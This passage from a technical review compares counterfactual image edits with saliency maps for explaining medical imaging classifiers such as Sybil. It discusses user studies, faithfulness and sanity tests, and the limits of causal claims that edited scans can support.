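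The region constraint is a step towards the nodule edits in the Sybil audit, which also fix what goes into the region:

| Method | Who chooses the place | What determines the new content | The classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted search | The algorithm | The classifier and a generative model | The researcher sets a target |
| Region-constrained search | The researcher or a saliency map | The classifier and a generative model | The researcher sets a target |
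| Removing or inserting a nodule | The researcher | A generative model, plus a donor nodule for insertions | The researcher measures it |

The 2024 paper uses only ordinary photographs. A medical version would need a generative model that can fill the region with realistic tissue, as the audit's bridge does.

### What readers learn from the edited images

Singla and colleagues showed 12 radiology residents six chest X-rays and the classifier's decision about whether the heart was enlarged in each. The residents rated how well they understood each decision from 1 to 5, first without an explanation and then with a saliency map, a CycleGAN edit and the new method's edits, shown in random order. The averages were 3.14 without an explanation, 3.31 with the saliency map, 3.24 with CycleGAN and 3.72 with the new method. Only the difference between the new method and no explanation was statistically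 significant.

The residents chose the new method as most helpful in 57% of cases. A results table gives 0.24 instead, but the reported test statistic fits 57% much better, so 0.24 is probably a misprint.

These ratings measure how well the residents felt they understood the classifier. When they saw no explanation, they often justified a high rating by saying that the decision was correct or by assuming that the classifier measured the heart as they did. Some also noticed changes in the brightness or density of the edited X-rays, and Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned a shortcut. But the residents mentioned such changes equally often for CycleGAN, which doesn't use the classifier, so the changes may come from the image generation.

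Mertes and colleagues used a more objective test. They recruited 118 people online, only eight of whom had experience in health care, and asked them to predict a classifier's decisions on 12 X-rays. The classifier was wrong on half of these, so medical knowledge alone wouldn't give the right answers. Each participant saw one kind of explanation: the edited X-ray, LIME, or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), another saliency method. People who saw the edited X-rays predicted the decisions about 1.5 standard deviations better than those who saw LIME or LRP.

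However, the edited X-rays largely revealed the classifier's decision. A counterfactual always moves away from that decision, so if the lungs become clearer, the classifier must have predicted pneumonia. A saliency map doesn't reveal the decision in this way. A fairer test would ask participants to predict decisions on new X-rays shown without explanations.

The participants also described in their own words what the classifier looked for, which they couldn't infer as directly from the direction of the edit. The counterfactual group, who saw the edited X-rays, mentioned hazy lungs more often than the other two groups. The LIME group trusted the classifier about as much as the counterfactual group did, despite predicting its decisions much less accurately.

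Ilanchezian and colleagues tested whether experts could recognise the edits to the retinal images. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers, including some of the study's authors, tried to find the edited photograph among three. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Ophthalmologists found 90% of the images from an older method that doesn't use diffusion.

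In a second test, five ophthalmologists looked for retinopathy in 20 real and 20 edited photographs. They classified 81% of the real photographs correctly and assigned 78% of the edited ones to the class the edit was meant to produce. This suggests that the added and removed lesions were meaningful, but the researchers had selected edited images that most participants in the first test had taken for real. The study was also small, and the confidence interval for accuracy on the edited images runs from about 64% to 88%.

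The method did less well on optical coherence tomography, which shows the retina's layers in cross-section. Ophthalmologists spotted two-thirds of the scans that the search had edited to look healthy. In severe cases, the search filled the fluid pockets with normal-looking tissue but left the retina swollen. Inpainting a tumour causes the same problem if it leaves the surrounding tissue displaced.

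### Splitting the change afterwards

Once a search has found an edit, a researcher can separate its components and measure each one. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, do this for microscope images of tumours. Their tool, MoPaDi, compresses an image into 512 numbers $z$, from which a classifier makes its prediction. The search moves these numbers in the direction $g$ that raises the score of the target class fastest,

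$$\hat{z} = z + 512\,\alpha\, g,$$

and a diffusion model turns the result back into an image. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit. For a linear classifier, this is the straight-line edit from the chest X-ray example, with 512 features instead of three. MoPaDi requires a classifier that works on its own 512 numbers, so it can't audit an existing product as it stands.

One classifier predicted microsatellite instability, a genetic marker, in bowel cancer with only moderate accuracy (AUC 0.73). Three pathologists compared 52 original images with their edited versions. When the edits raised the predicted probability of the marker, the pathologists saw fewer organised glands, more solid growth and more mucus, all of which earlier research had linked to the marker. But they worked from a checklist of relevant features, so their comparison was better at confirming expected changes than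 at recording unexpected ones.

Four raters also tried to tell real images from edited ones across several cancers. They mistook 41.7% of the edited images for real ones but recognised real images more reliably, so they distinguished the two better than chance.

The edits often changed the colour of the tissue as well. Hospitals stain their slides differently, and a classifier could use the colour as a clue to where a patient was treated. To test this, Žigutytė and colleagues made two hybrids of each pair: $x_{\text{stain}}$, with the original tissue in the new colours, and $x_{\text{tissue}}$, with the new tissue in the original colours. If $s$ is the classifier's raw score for the target class, the contribution of the stain is

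$$\varphi_{\text{stain}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(s(x_{\text{stain}}) - s(x)\big) + \big(s(\hat{x}) - s(x_{\text{tissue}})\big)\Big].$$

This is a Shapley value, which the Sybil audit also uses for nodules. It averages the effect of the new colours on the original tissue and on the new tissue. For edits towards the marker, the score rose by a median of 8.9, with median contributions of 7.4 from the tissue and 1.1 from the stain. The split is approximate because the colour-transfer software may also alter some of the tissue's structure, but the difference is large enough to suggest that this classifier relies mainly on the tissue.

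## How edited-image explanations compare with saliency maps

Searching for an edit requires a generative model, and removing a nodule also requires a mask. Saliency maps require neither, and researchers use them far more often than edited scans. But the common maps don't measure how the classifier's output would change if a lesion were gone, and their scores can differ greatly from the effect of removing it.

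### What the common maps compute

The simplest map is the gradient. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the classifier's log-odds $f$ would change if that pixel became slightly brighter:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

One backward pass through the network gives all these slopes at once. But a slope describes a small change, and removing a lesion is a large one. Suppose the log-odds depend on a nodule's density $s$, where 0 is healthy lung and 1 is the nodule as it appears in the scan:

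$$f(s) = -3 + 5\,\min(s,\, 0.5).$$

The log-odds rise until the nodule reaches half its density and then stay flat. At full density ($s=1$) the slope is zero, so the gradient map is blank over the nodule. Yet removing the nodule lowers the log-odds from −0.5 to −3.0, and the predicted risk from 38% to 5%. This problem is called saturation.

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the slopes along a path. The path starts at a baseline image $\bar{x}$, in which the feature is absent, and ends at the real one:

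$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x-\bar{x}) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the slope is 5 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the nodule scores 2.5, which equals its log-odds shift. In general, the pixel scores add up to the difference in log-odds between the image and the baseline. If the baseline is the same scan with the nodule inpainted, every voxel outside the mask scores zero, and the scores inside it add up to the nodule's shift. Integrated gradients could therefore show which parts of a nodule account for its shift, though the half-faded nodules along the path may not resemble anything in the training data.

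The methods also give different results when a scan contains two nodules. Suppose a classifier uses max pooling, the nodules produce responses of 1.0 and 0.9, and the log-odds are −3 plus 2.5 times the larger response.

| Score | Stronger nodule | Weaker nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, per unit of response | 2.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, from a scan with neither | 2.5 | 0 |
| Removing one nodule and leaving the other | 0.25 | 0 |
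| Inserting one nodule into a scan with neither | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Shapley value | 1.375 | 1.125 |

Both gradient methods give the stronger nodule all the credit, although removing only that nodule would hardly change the prediction. Integrated gradients fades both nodules in together, so the weaker one never produces the larger response. The Shapley value divides the credit almost equally because it also uses the scans that contain only one of the nodules.

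Grad-CAM, the most popular map in medical imaging, works on the network's last grid of features instead of the pixels. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, describe the calculation for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that turns a chest X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels into a grid of 10 × 10 cells with 1,024 features each. If $A_k(u,v)$ is feature $k$ in one cell of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, and $z$ is the class score, the map is

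$$L(u,v) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u,v)\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A_k(u,v)}.$$

The software stretches the Grad-CAM grid to the size of the X-ray, which is why the maps look blurry. Each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, but its value also depends on pixels well outside that square.

DenseNet-121 averages each feature over the grid and then takes a weighted sum, with weights $w_k$ and a constant $b$. For networks of this kind, Grad-CAM reduces to an older method, the class activation map $M(u,v)=\sum_k w_k A_k(u,v)$, apart from a constant factor and the removal of negative values. The full map satisfies

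$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = z - b.$$

Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the map is a spatial rearrangement of the class score and provides no independent check on it. The same identity shows how the map relates to an edit. When $z$ is the log-odds, subtracting the equation for the scan without the structure from the one for the scan with it gives

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\big[M_{\text{with}}(u,v) - M_{\text{without}}(u,v)\big].$$

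The log-odds shift is therefore the average change in the map. Suppose a nodule occupies a cell with a value of 150 in a 10 × 10 grid. The cell contributes 1.5 to the log-odds, but if healthy lung would have given it a value of 50, the nodule's shift is only 1.0, assuming that no other cell changes. A single map can't supply that 50. (Sybil uses max and attention pooling, so this identity doesn't hold for it.)

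### Maps of scrambled networks

A saliency map that explains a classifier should change when the classifier does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the maps at each stage. Second, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

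Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods hardly changed even when the entire network was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training. Such a map could neatly trace the outline of a nodule even if the network had learned nothing about nodules.

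With integrated gradients, randomising just the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the class and which counted against it. But the sizes of the scores still followed the original map, and a viewer could make out the bird in the photograph even after several blocks of layers had been randomised. This is because integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the image's difference from the baseline, so the image remains visible whatever the gradients are.

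*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps (2021)* argues that the outcome also depends on the images used for the test. The researchers built pictures containing two objects and trained one network to identify the first and another to identify the second. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network, and its maps differed from those for a random network. When a picture contains only one object, an edge detector and a good explanation may highlight nearly the same pixels. So the original failure doesn't prove that guided backpropagation always ignores the network, but it does mean that a convincing map of a picture with one obvious object is very weak evidence that the map depends on the network.

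Passing the tests also proves little, since it shows only that the map depends on the network in some way. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays in ways that experts found hard to spot. The changes lowered the AUC of a commercial prototype by 8.6% but left its saliency map unaffected, so a user could not have told from the map that the predictions had got worse.

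An edit chosen in advance can't fail in this way. The nodule-free scan is the same for every classifier, but the explanation is a score, calculated as the difference between two outputs of the classifier being tested, so it changes if the output changes.

### Maps against radiologists

Most medical tests of saliency maps compare them with outlines drawn by radiologists. The best-known benchmark, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, on ten findings in chest X-rays from Stanford. Two radiologists outlined the findings, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again to provide a human benchmark.

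Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average about a quarter lower than the second group's. Its hit rate, meaning how often the map's highest point fell inside the outline, was 29% lower than that of the radiologists, who had marked the most representative point by hand. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or occurred several times in one image. Results were worst for lung lesions, the category closest to the nodules in the Sybil audit, with 76% less overlap and a 66% lower hit rate.

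The classifier detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97, but the saliency map's highest point landed on the device only 36% of the time. The map may be wrong, or the classifier may be detecting something that usually accompanies a device. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the saliency method causes the poor localisation. Inpainting the devices and measuring the change in the classifier's log-odds would help to distinguish these explanations.

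In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues asked whether a saliency map can warn a doctor that a particular prediction is wrong. They trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both models on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect.

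Grad-CAM passed a weight-randomisation test on both models. On the Stanford benchmark, its hit rate was 0.575 for DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for the transformer, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. Each map also received a score for how strongly it was concentrated on the chest, with 1 meaning no more than chance. For DenseNet-121, the median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct flags and false alarms.

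The next table shows how well two measures separated DenseNet-121's correct flags from its false alarms. The values are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Confidence is the distance in log-odds between the prediction and the threshold for raising a flag.

| Test site | Map's concentration on the chest | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
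| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

At the training hospital, maps concentrated on the chest were slightly *more* likely to accompany a false alarm after the researchers adjusted for confidence. In Hanoi the relationship was reversed. As a result, an error detector calibrated at the training hospital to use both confidence and the map did worse in Hanoi than one using confidence alone. The researchers attribute much of the reversal to differences in which findings the model flagged at each hospital.

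However, concentration on the chest is a crude measure, because a map that highlights the wrong lung scores as well as one that highlights the right lesion. A finer measure might detect more errors. The result still counts against the usual way of using these maps, in which a doctor takes a bright patch somewhere in the lungs as a sign that the prediction is sound.

### Letting edits draw the map

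Saliency and editing can also be combined. Chang and colleagues built FIDO, a method that searches for the pixels that matter and fills the rest of the picture with a generative inpainter. They considered two versions of the search. If $r$ is a region, $|r|$ its size and $f$ the log-odds, the two are

$$\min_r \; f(x \text{ with } r \text{ inpainted}) + \lambda |r|$$

and

$$\min_r \; -f(x \text{ with everything except } r \text{ inpainted}) + \lambda |r|.$$

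The first looks for the smallest region whose removal lowers the score, and the second looks for the smallest region that is enough by itself to keep the score high. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large region.

Trying every region is impossible, so FIDO gives each pixel its own probability of being inpainted. It draws a batch of random masks from these probabilities, fills the holes and runs the classifier. It then adjusts the probabilities to improve the objective. After 300 batches, the probabilities form the map. This takes about a minute per image and requires gradients from the classifier.

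The two searches can give different answers for the same scan. If either of two nodules is enough for a high risk score, the first search has to remove both to lower the score, while the second has to keep only one to preserve it. If the score is high only when both are present, the first search has to remove only one, while the second has to keep both. Running both searches would therefore reveal some of the interactions that a single map does not show.

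Chang and colleagues preferred the second search because the first produced more artefacts. The first search succeeds if it finds any mask that disrupts the prediction, and even a coarse grid of 56 × 56 cells has $2^{3136}$ possible masks. A scattering of small holes may disrupt the prediction without removing the object, making the result an adversarial example instead of an explanation. A better inpainter or a penalty on ragged masks reduces the problem, but a strong penalty can also erase real signals.

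The second search has its own drawback in medicine, because the inpainter must rebuild almost the entire scan around one small region, and inpainters work best on small holes.

FIDO did worse than Grad-CAM on one measure and better on another. The researchers first drew a box around the highlighted pixels and compared it with a box drawn by people. FIDO missed the object in 57.0% of photographs, more than Grad-CAM (41.9%) or a fixed box in the centre of every picture (46.9%). The researchers then cropped each photograph to its box, enlarged the crop and ran the classifier on it. This second measure, the Saliency Metric, gives lower, better scores to small boxes that keep the classifier's probability high. FIDO scored −0.021, better than Grad-CAM (0.433) or the boxes drawn by people (0.392).

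FIDO probably does badly on the first measure because it highlights the few pixels the classifier needs, which may be a bird's head rather than the whole bird. In a photograph of a tench, it highlighted part of the net around the fish, which a classifier may well use but a person drawing a box would leave out.

### Mammograms

Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020) adapted the first of these searches to mammograms in *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*. They trained a classifier to separate scans with masses from healthy ones, and an inpainter on healthy scans only. They then optimised a mask for each scan over 100 steps, so that inpainting the masked area would lower the classifier's probability of a mass as much as possible. They penalised large or ragged masks to keep the search away from scattered holes.

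In a first check of the inpainter, filling random holes in healthy tissue lowered the classifier's AUC only from 0.89 on unedited scans to 0.88, so the filling alone did little harm. Inpainting the masses lowered the AUC to 0.83.

That last AUC should have been about 0.5 if the classifier relied only on the masses and the inpainter removed them completely. Some of each mass may have survived, or the classifier may use signs in the surrounding breast. It may also have learned a shortcut. The scans with masses came from a curated subset of the collection and the healthy ones came from the original, so any difference in processing would help it tell them apart.

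The researchers then measured the distance between the centre of each highlighted region and the centre of the mass. Activation maps and gradient maps score every pixel, so the researchers kept only the highest-scoring 50%, 25% or 10% of pixels.

| Pixels kept in the other two maps | Search with inpainting | Activation map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 | 200 | 164 |
| 25% | 137 | 182 | 163 |
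| 10% | 137 | 144 | 166 |

The search does much better than the activation map at the loosest threshold, but only 7 pixels better at the tightest. The search's masks covered about 2% of the breast, so even the 10% threshold left the activation map with a region several times as large. Cutting that region to 2% as well would have been a fairer comparison and might have eliminated the difference. All the distances are also large relative to the scans, which measured 576 × 448 pixels. A distance of 137 pixels is almost a quarter of the longer side.

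Without the penalties on size and smoothness, the search's average distance rose to 163 pixels, about the same as the gradient map's. Much of the search's advantage therefore comes from the researchers' assumption that an explanation should be one compact patch. This is reasonable for a mass but would not be for emphysema.

The same group soon made the method about 2,000 times as fast. In *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (Lenis, Major and colleagues, 2020), they trained a second network to predict the mask directly from the classifier's internal features. The inpainter is needed only during training. The new network produced 75 maps per second, while the search took 27 seconds per map. It was also faster than their versions of Grad-CAM (50 per second) and the gradient map (31 per second).

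It found 45% of the masses, under a lenient rule that accepted a small overlap between boxes. Grad-CAM found between 6% and 28%, depending on the threshold, and the gradient map between 25% and 30%. Lenis and colleagues also report that randomising their network's weights turned the maps into noise, which they count as passing the test of Adebayo and colleagues. But a drawing network with random weights would produce noise anyway. The informative test is to randomise only the classifier part of the drawing network.

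The search edits the scan and runs the classifier on the result, while the faster network only predicts which edit would work, so its explanations are less certain. The prediction could be wrong for an unusual patient. Checking it requires one inpainting and one more run of the classifier.

*Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for chest X-rays that measures how the classifier responds to edits. A GAN generates a healthy version of a diseased X-ray, and the software divides the image into segments, partly according to where the two versions differ. It then replaces different combinations of segments with their healthy counterparts, runs the classifier on each mixture and fits a regression equation to the outputs.

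The equation gives each segment a score. The researchers also report how far the equation's predictions are from the classifier's real outputs, which is rarely done for saliency methods. The method can detect overdetermination, where any one of several segments is enough to give a probability close to 1. For fluid around the lungs, it beat Grad-CAM, LIME and other methods by an average of 27% on a test of whether the important segments matched the marked disease.

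### COGENT and the tumour mask

*COGENT* (Rząsa, Zabdyr and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison on Sybil. Sobieski and Grzywaczewski, who worked on the Sybil audit, are also co-authors of this paper. COGENT represents a CT scan as a large set of Gaussians, which are soft three-dimensional blobs with a position, size, orientation, opacity and brightness. It renders the blobs as slices, passes these to Sybil, and uses Sybil's gradients to adjust the blobs in small steps that raise or lower the predicted risk. The blobs that change most form the explanation.

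Blobs make the edits smoother. When the researchers ran a similar search directly on the voxels, it left speckled noise across the scan, the kind of adversarial artefact that Chang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

COGENT scored 0.28 on a measure of how well the explanation overlaps with the tumour, compared with 0.08 for Grad-CAM, 0.07 for the gradient map and 0.03 for integrated gradients. But COGENT was given the tumour's outline in advance and could change only the blobs inside it, while the other methods had to locate the tumour within the whole scan. A method that picked blobs inside the outline at random, without using Sybil, would also have had a large advantage. To make the comparison fair, Rząsa and colleagues could let COGENT change blobs throughout the lungs, or delete everything outside the outline from the other maps.

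COGENT has little or no lead on the perturbation score, which depends on Sybil's output. COGENT scored 0.0396, three gradient-based methods scored between 0.0375 and 0.0395, and Grad-CAM scored 0.0263. If higher is better, COGENT leads by 0.0001, and if lower is better, Grad-CAM has the best score. Either way, the scores don't show that COGENT describes Sybil much better than the older maps do.

A radiologist also judged that the edits made the disease look milder in 40% of cases and more severe in 20%, and rated the other 40% neutral. If all these edits were meant to lower the risk, the changes that make a tumour safer by Sybil's predictions often differ from those that make it look milder to a radiologist. The search may also have found changes that affect Sybil's predictions but have no medical meaning, as adversarial examples do.

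### Agreement with radiologists is not faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it identifies the regions that substantially influence the classifier's output, and no others. Overlap with a lesion instead measures whether the explanation matches a radiologist's judgment of where the disease is.

Software that outlined every lung nodule without using the classifier would do extremely well on the localisation tests above, but it would explain nothing about the classifier, because it would draw the same map for Sybil as for a network with random weights. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) recommends this kind of software, a detection or segmentation model, whenever the aim is to locate the disease.

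Localisation tests can penalise faithful saliency maps. In the Sybil audit, two ECG electrodes doubled the predicted risk of a patient without cancer. A faithful map of that prediction should highlight the electrodes, which would lower its score. The worse a classifier's reasoning is, the more the test penalises a faithful map. Researchers who choose a saliency method for its overlap with lesions may therefore end up with the one least likely to reveal shortcuts.

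Localisation becomes informative once there is separate evidence that the classifier uses the lesion. If inpainting a nodule removes most of the predicted risk, a saliency map that is blank over the nodule omits an important region. Researchers could test maps against the audit's nodule scores by adding up each map's values within every nodule and checking whether the nodules with the highest totals also have the largest log-odds shifts.

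The usual test of faithfulness, the deletion score, already relies on crude edits because it blanks out pixels, starting with the highest-ranked. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran this test on a breast MRI classifier with four ways of removing a patch. Three used a fixed intensity, and the fourth, attention masking, makes a transformer skip the patch. The table gives the average confidence during deletion for three of their explanation methods and for a random order, where lower is better.

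| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black patches, none of the methods clearly beats a random order. The classifier chooses among three classes, so its confidence is about 0.33 when it can't tell them apart. The black patches seem to destroy the prediction almost immediately, wherever they are. With attention masking, all three methods clearly beat the random order, but HiResCAM does much worse than the other two, which tie.

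Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the methods changes with the filler. The evidence for this is weak at the top of the ranking, because Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places by margins well within the uncertainty. More importantly, a bad filler can make a useful map look worthless. The classifier was only moderately accurate (AUC 0.73), although a map should be faithful to a weak model too.

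Attention masking works only for transformers, and Sybil's encoder is convolutional. For a network like Sybil, realistic inpainting is probably the closest substitute.

### Cost and access

Researchers often choose a method based on the resources they have. The table compares what each method requires to explain one scan, excluding the time needed to train any generative model.

| Method | Computing cost | Mask needed in advance | Finest detail | Needs the network's internals |
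|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | One forward and one backward pass | No | Pixel | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Many such passes | No, but needs a baseline | Pixel | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | One forward and one backward pass | No | Cell of a coarse grid | Yes |
| Occlusion | One run per position of the patch | No | Patch | No |
| FIDO | About a minute | No | Cell of a 56 × 56 grid | Yes |
| Mammogram search | 27 seconds | No | Small region | Yes |
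| Its faster successor | 1/75 of a second | No | Small region | Yes |
| COGENT | Repeated passes through renderer and classifier | Yes | Gaussian blob | Yes |
| Removing nodules | One inpainting per nodule, $2^N$ runs for $N$ nodules | Yes | Whole nodule | No |

Only occlusion and nodule removal work on a product whose maker reveals nothing but its outputs. Occlusion is much easier to set up because it needs no mask or generative model, but its scores also reflect the filler's effect on the classifier's output.

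Researchers can also use saliency maps and edits together. A Grad-CAM map takes a fraction of a second to compute and covers the entire image, so a researcher can use it to choose candidate regions and then inpaint each one to measure its effect. The Sybil audit did much the same with Sybil's attention map.

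## What causal claim an edited scan supports

When a researcher inpaints a nodule and the predicted risk falls, it is natural to say that the nodule caused the high prediction. This could mean three different things:

- Changing these voxels changed the classifier's output.
- The classifier uses the nodule.
- If the patient had never had the nodule, the scan would have looked like the edited one.

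The edit proves the claim about the voxels. It also supports the claim about the nodule, as long as it removed the nodule and changed nothing else that affects the classifier's output. It doesn't establish the claim about the patient, no matter how realistic the edited scan looks.

### Changing the input without changing the patient

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers an algorithm receives as input. The two normally match, but a researcher can change the numbers without changing the object. The algorithm computes its output from these numbers, so they cause the output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. The claim that changing a scan's voxels changed the classifier's output therefore needs no medical assumptions, and a researcher can check it by running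 the classifier on the original and edited scans.

The claim about the nodule depends on the quality of the edit. Let $x$ be the original scan and $\hat{x}$ the edited one. Let $x^{\circ}$ be an ideal edit, with real healthy tissue in the nodule's place and nothing else changed. Then

$$f(x) - f(\hat{x}) = \big[f(x) - f(x^{\circ})\big] + \big[f(x^{\circ}) - f(\hat{x})\big].$$

The left side is the shift the researcher measures. The first bracket is the nodule's effect, and the second is the editing error, which could come from a leftover rim, an erased vessel or a trace of the inpainter. If the measured shift is 1.35 and the editing error is 0.30, the nodule's effect is 1.05. Nobody has the ideal edit, so researchers have to estimate the error indirectly.

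Even a perfect edit shows only how a structure affects the model's output, not whether the structure causes the disease. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts more drownings when someone raises the ice-cream sales in its input, although ice-cream sales don't cause drownings. Cheng, Xu and colleagues prove that, under strict conditions, an input has an average effect on the output exactly when it is a direct cause of the real outcome. The model must reproduce the probabilities in the data precisely, the data must reflect the causal structure and include every relevant variable, and no input may be an effect of the outcome. Medical images usually violate the last condition, because a visible tumour is an effect of the cancer.

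In the Sybil audit, for example, taking the electrodes off the patient before the scan would probably have lowered the predicted risk, but it would not have changed the patient's chance of cancer.

### Intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. For a brain tumour and the swelling around it, they could be:

- Association: how often do patients with a tumour also have swelling?
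- Intervention: if doctors could prevent the tumour in a whole group of patients, how many would still have swelling?
- Counterfactual: this patient has a tumour and swelling. Would this patient have had the swelling without the tumour?

Pearl's procedure for a counterfactual has three steps. Abduction infers the patient's unobserved background factors from the scan and other evidence. Action sets the tumour to "absent". Prediction then recalculates everything that depends on the tumour, with the background factors unchanged.

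A researcher can find out how an edit changes the classifier's output by running the classifier again on the edited scan, because a trained network with fixed weights has no unobserved background factors. Sobieski and colleagues describe nodule removal with Pearl's do-operator, the notation for setting a variable from outside. This is reasonable when the variable is the classifier's input. They also place counterfactual explanations on the "highest rung" of Pearl's ladder. That is right for the classifier's output, but it would be wrong for the patient's anatomy, because the search for these explanations doesn't model how a disease changes the surrounding tissue.

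Suppose a classifier's log-odds are −3.0 for a normal brain, a tumour adds 2.0 and swelling adds 1.5.

| Scan | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with tumour and swelling | 0.5 | 62% |
| Tumour inpainted, swelling left in place | −1.5 | 18% |
| Tumour and swelling both removed | −3.0 | 5% |

Inpainting the tumour shifts the classifier's output by 2.0, which correctly measures its response to the tumour itself. But if the tumour caused the swelling, the patient's scan without the disease would have been the one in the last row, and the shift would have been 3.5. The scan in the middle row may show a brain that this patient would never have had, even if it looks real to a radiologist.

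### What data can reveal about the missing scan

Training a better generative model on more scans would not by itself solve this problem. Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove that images and their labels almost never determine what a counterfactual image should look like. Even adding a correct diagram of which features cause which isn't enough. They construct causal models that fit the data and assumptions equally well but disagree about the counterfactual, which is identifiable only if all such models agree.

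In their example, 40% of old people and 20% of young people have grey hair. An editor has to make a young man without grey hair look old. His hair turns grey with 40% probability in one model and 25% in another. The two models produce the same photographs and have the same causal diagram, but differ in whether the factors that make someone grey when young would also make that person grey when old. In a third model, age and hair colour are linked only by a common cause, so the edit should never turn his hair grey. This model also fits the photographs, but has a different diagram.

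Unlabelled features are a further problem. Pan and Bareinboim describe two models in which, at every age, half of the people smile. Ageing never changes whether a person smiles in the first model, but always does in the second. No collection of photographs of different people could distinguish the two models.

Data can limit the possible answers to a counterfactual question even when they don't determine a single one. Suppose 80% of patients with a certain tumour have swelling, compared with 10% of similar people without the tumour, and that nothing else influences both the tumour and the swelling. For a patient who has both, the chance that the swelling would have occurred without the tumour is between 0% and 12.5%. It is highest if everyone who would have swelling without the tumour would also have it with the tumour, since 10/80 is 12.5%. An edit that removes the tumour and keeps the swelling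 is therefore the right counterfactual for at most one in eight such patients.

Pan and Bareinboim use limits of this kind as a fallback. The user names the features that matter, and their method keeps the probabilities for those features within the possible range. Other features may change arbitrarily, so the method is more useful for a short list of known signs than for a whole scan.

Stronger assumptions can give a single answer. In *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) assume that there are no hidden common causes and that the image depends on the background factors through a monotone function, which roughly means that individuals keep their rank when a cause changes. They obtain this function from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. The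 corresponding assumption in the swelling example is that anyone who would have swelling without a tumour would also have it with one, which selects the 12.5% answer.

They tested the method on points from ellipses, where the right answers are known. Its average error was 0.8%, compared with 607% for an earlier method. On chest X-rays, where the right answers are unknown, they checked whether the edits had the intended effect. A classifier that predicts race had an AUC on the edited X-rays within 1.2 percentage points of its AUC on real ones. For an earlier editor, the gap was 8.6 to 16.0 points. But De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warn that such scores "should not be construed as evidence of causal validity".

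This doesn't contradict Pan and Bareinboim, who don't assume monotonicity. Whether diseases preserve patients' ranks is a biological question, and we can't answer it from scans taken at a single time.

Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, point out that researchers can't add such a guarantee to a finished generator. Many editors run a generator backwards to find the internal state that reproduces a scan, then run it forwards with a changed attribute. People often call the backward run "abduction", after Pearl's first step, but it recovers the patient's background factors only if the developers trained the generator as part of a suitable causal model.

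One example is a brain MRI in which someone reduces the brain's volume. The ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, must then grow, because the skull's volume is fixed. How much they grow in a particular person depends on factors that the scan and the causal diagram don't determine.

### One black box explaining another

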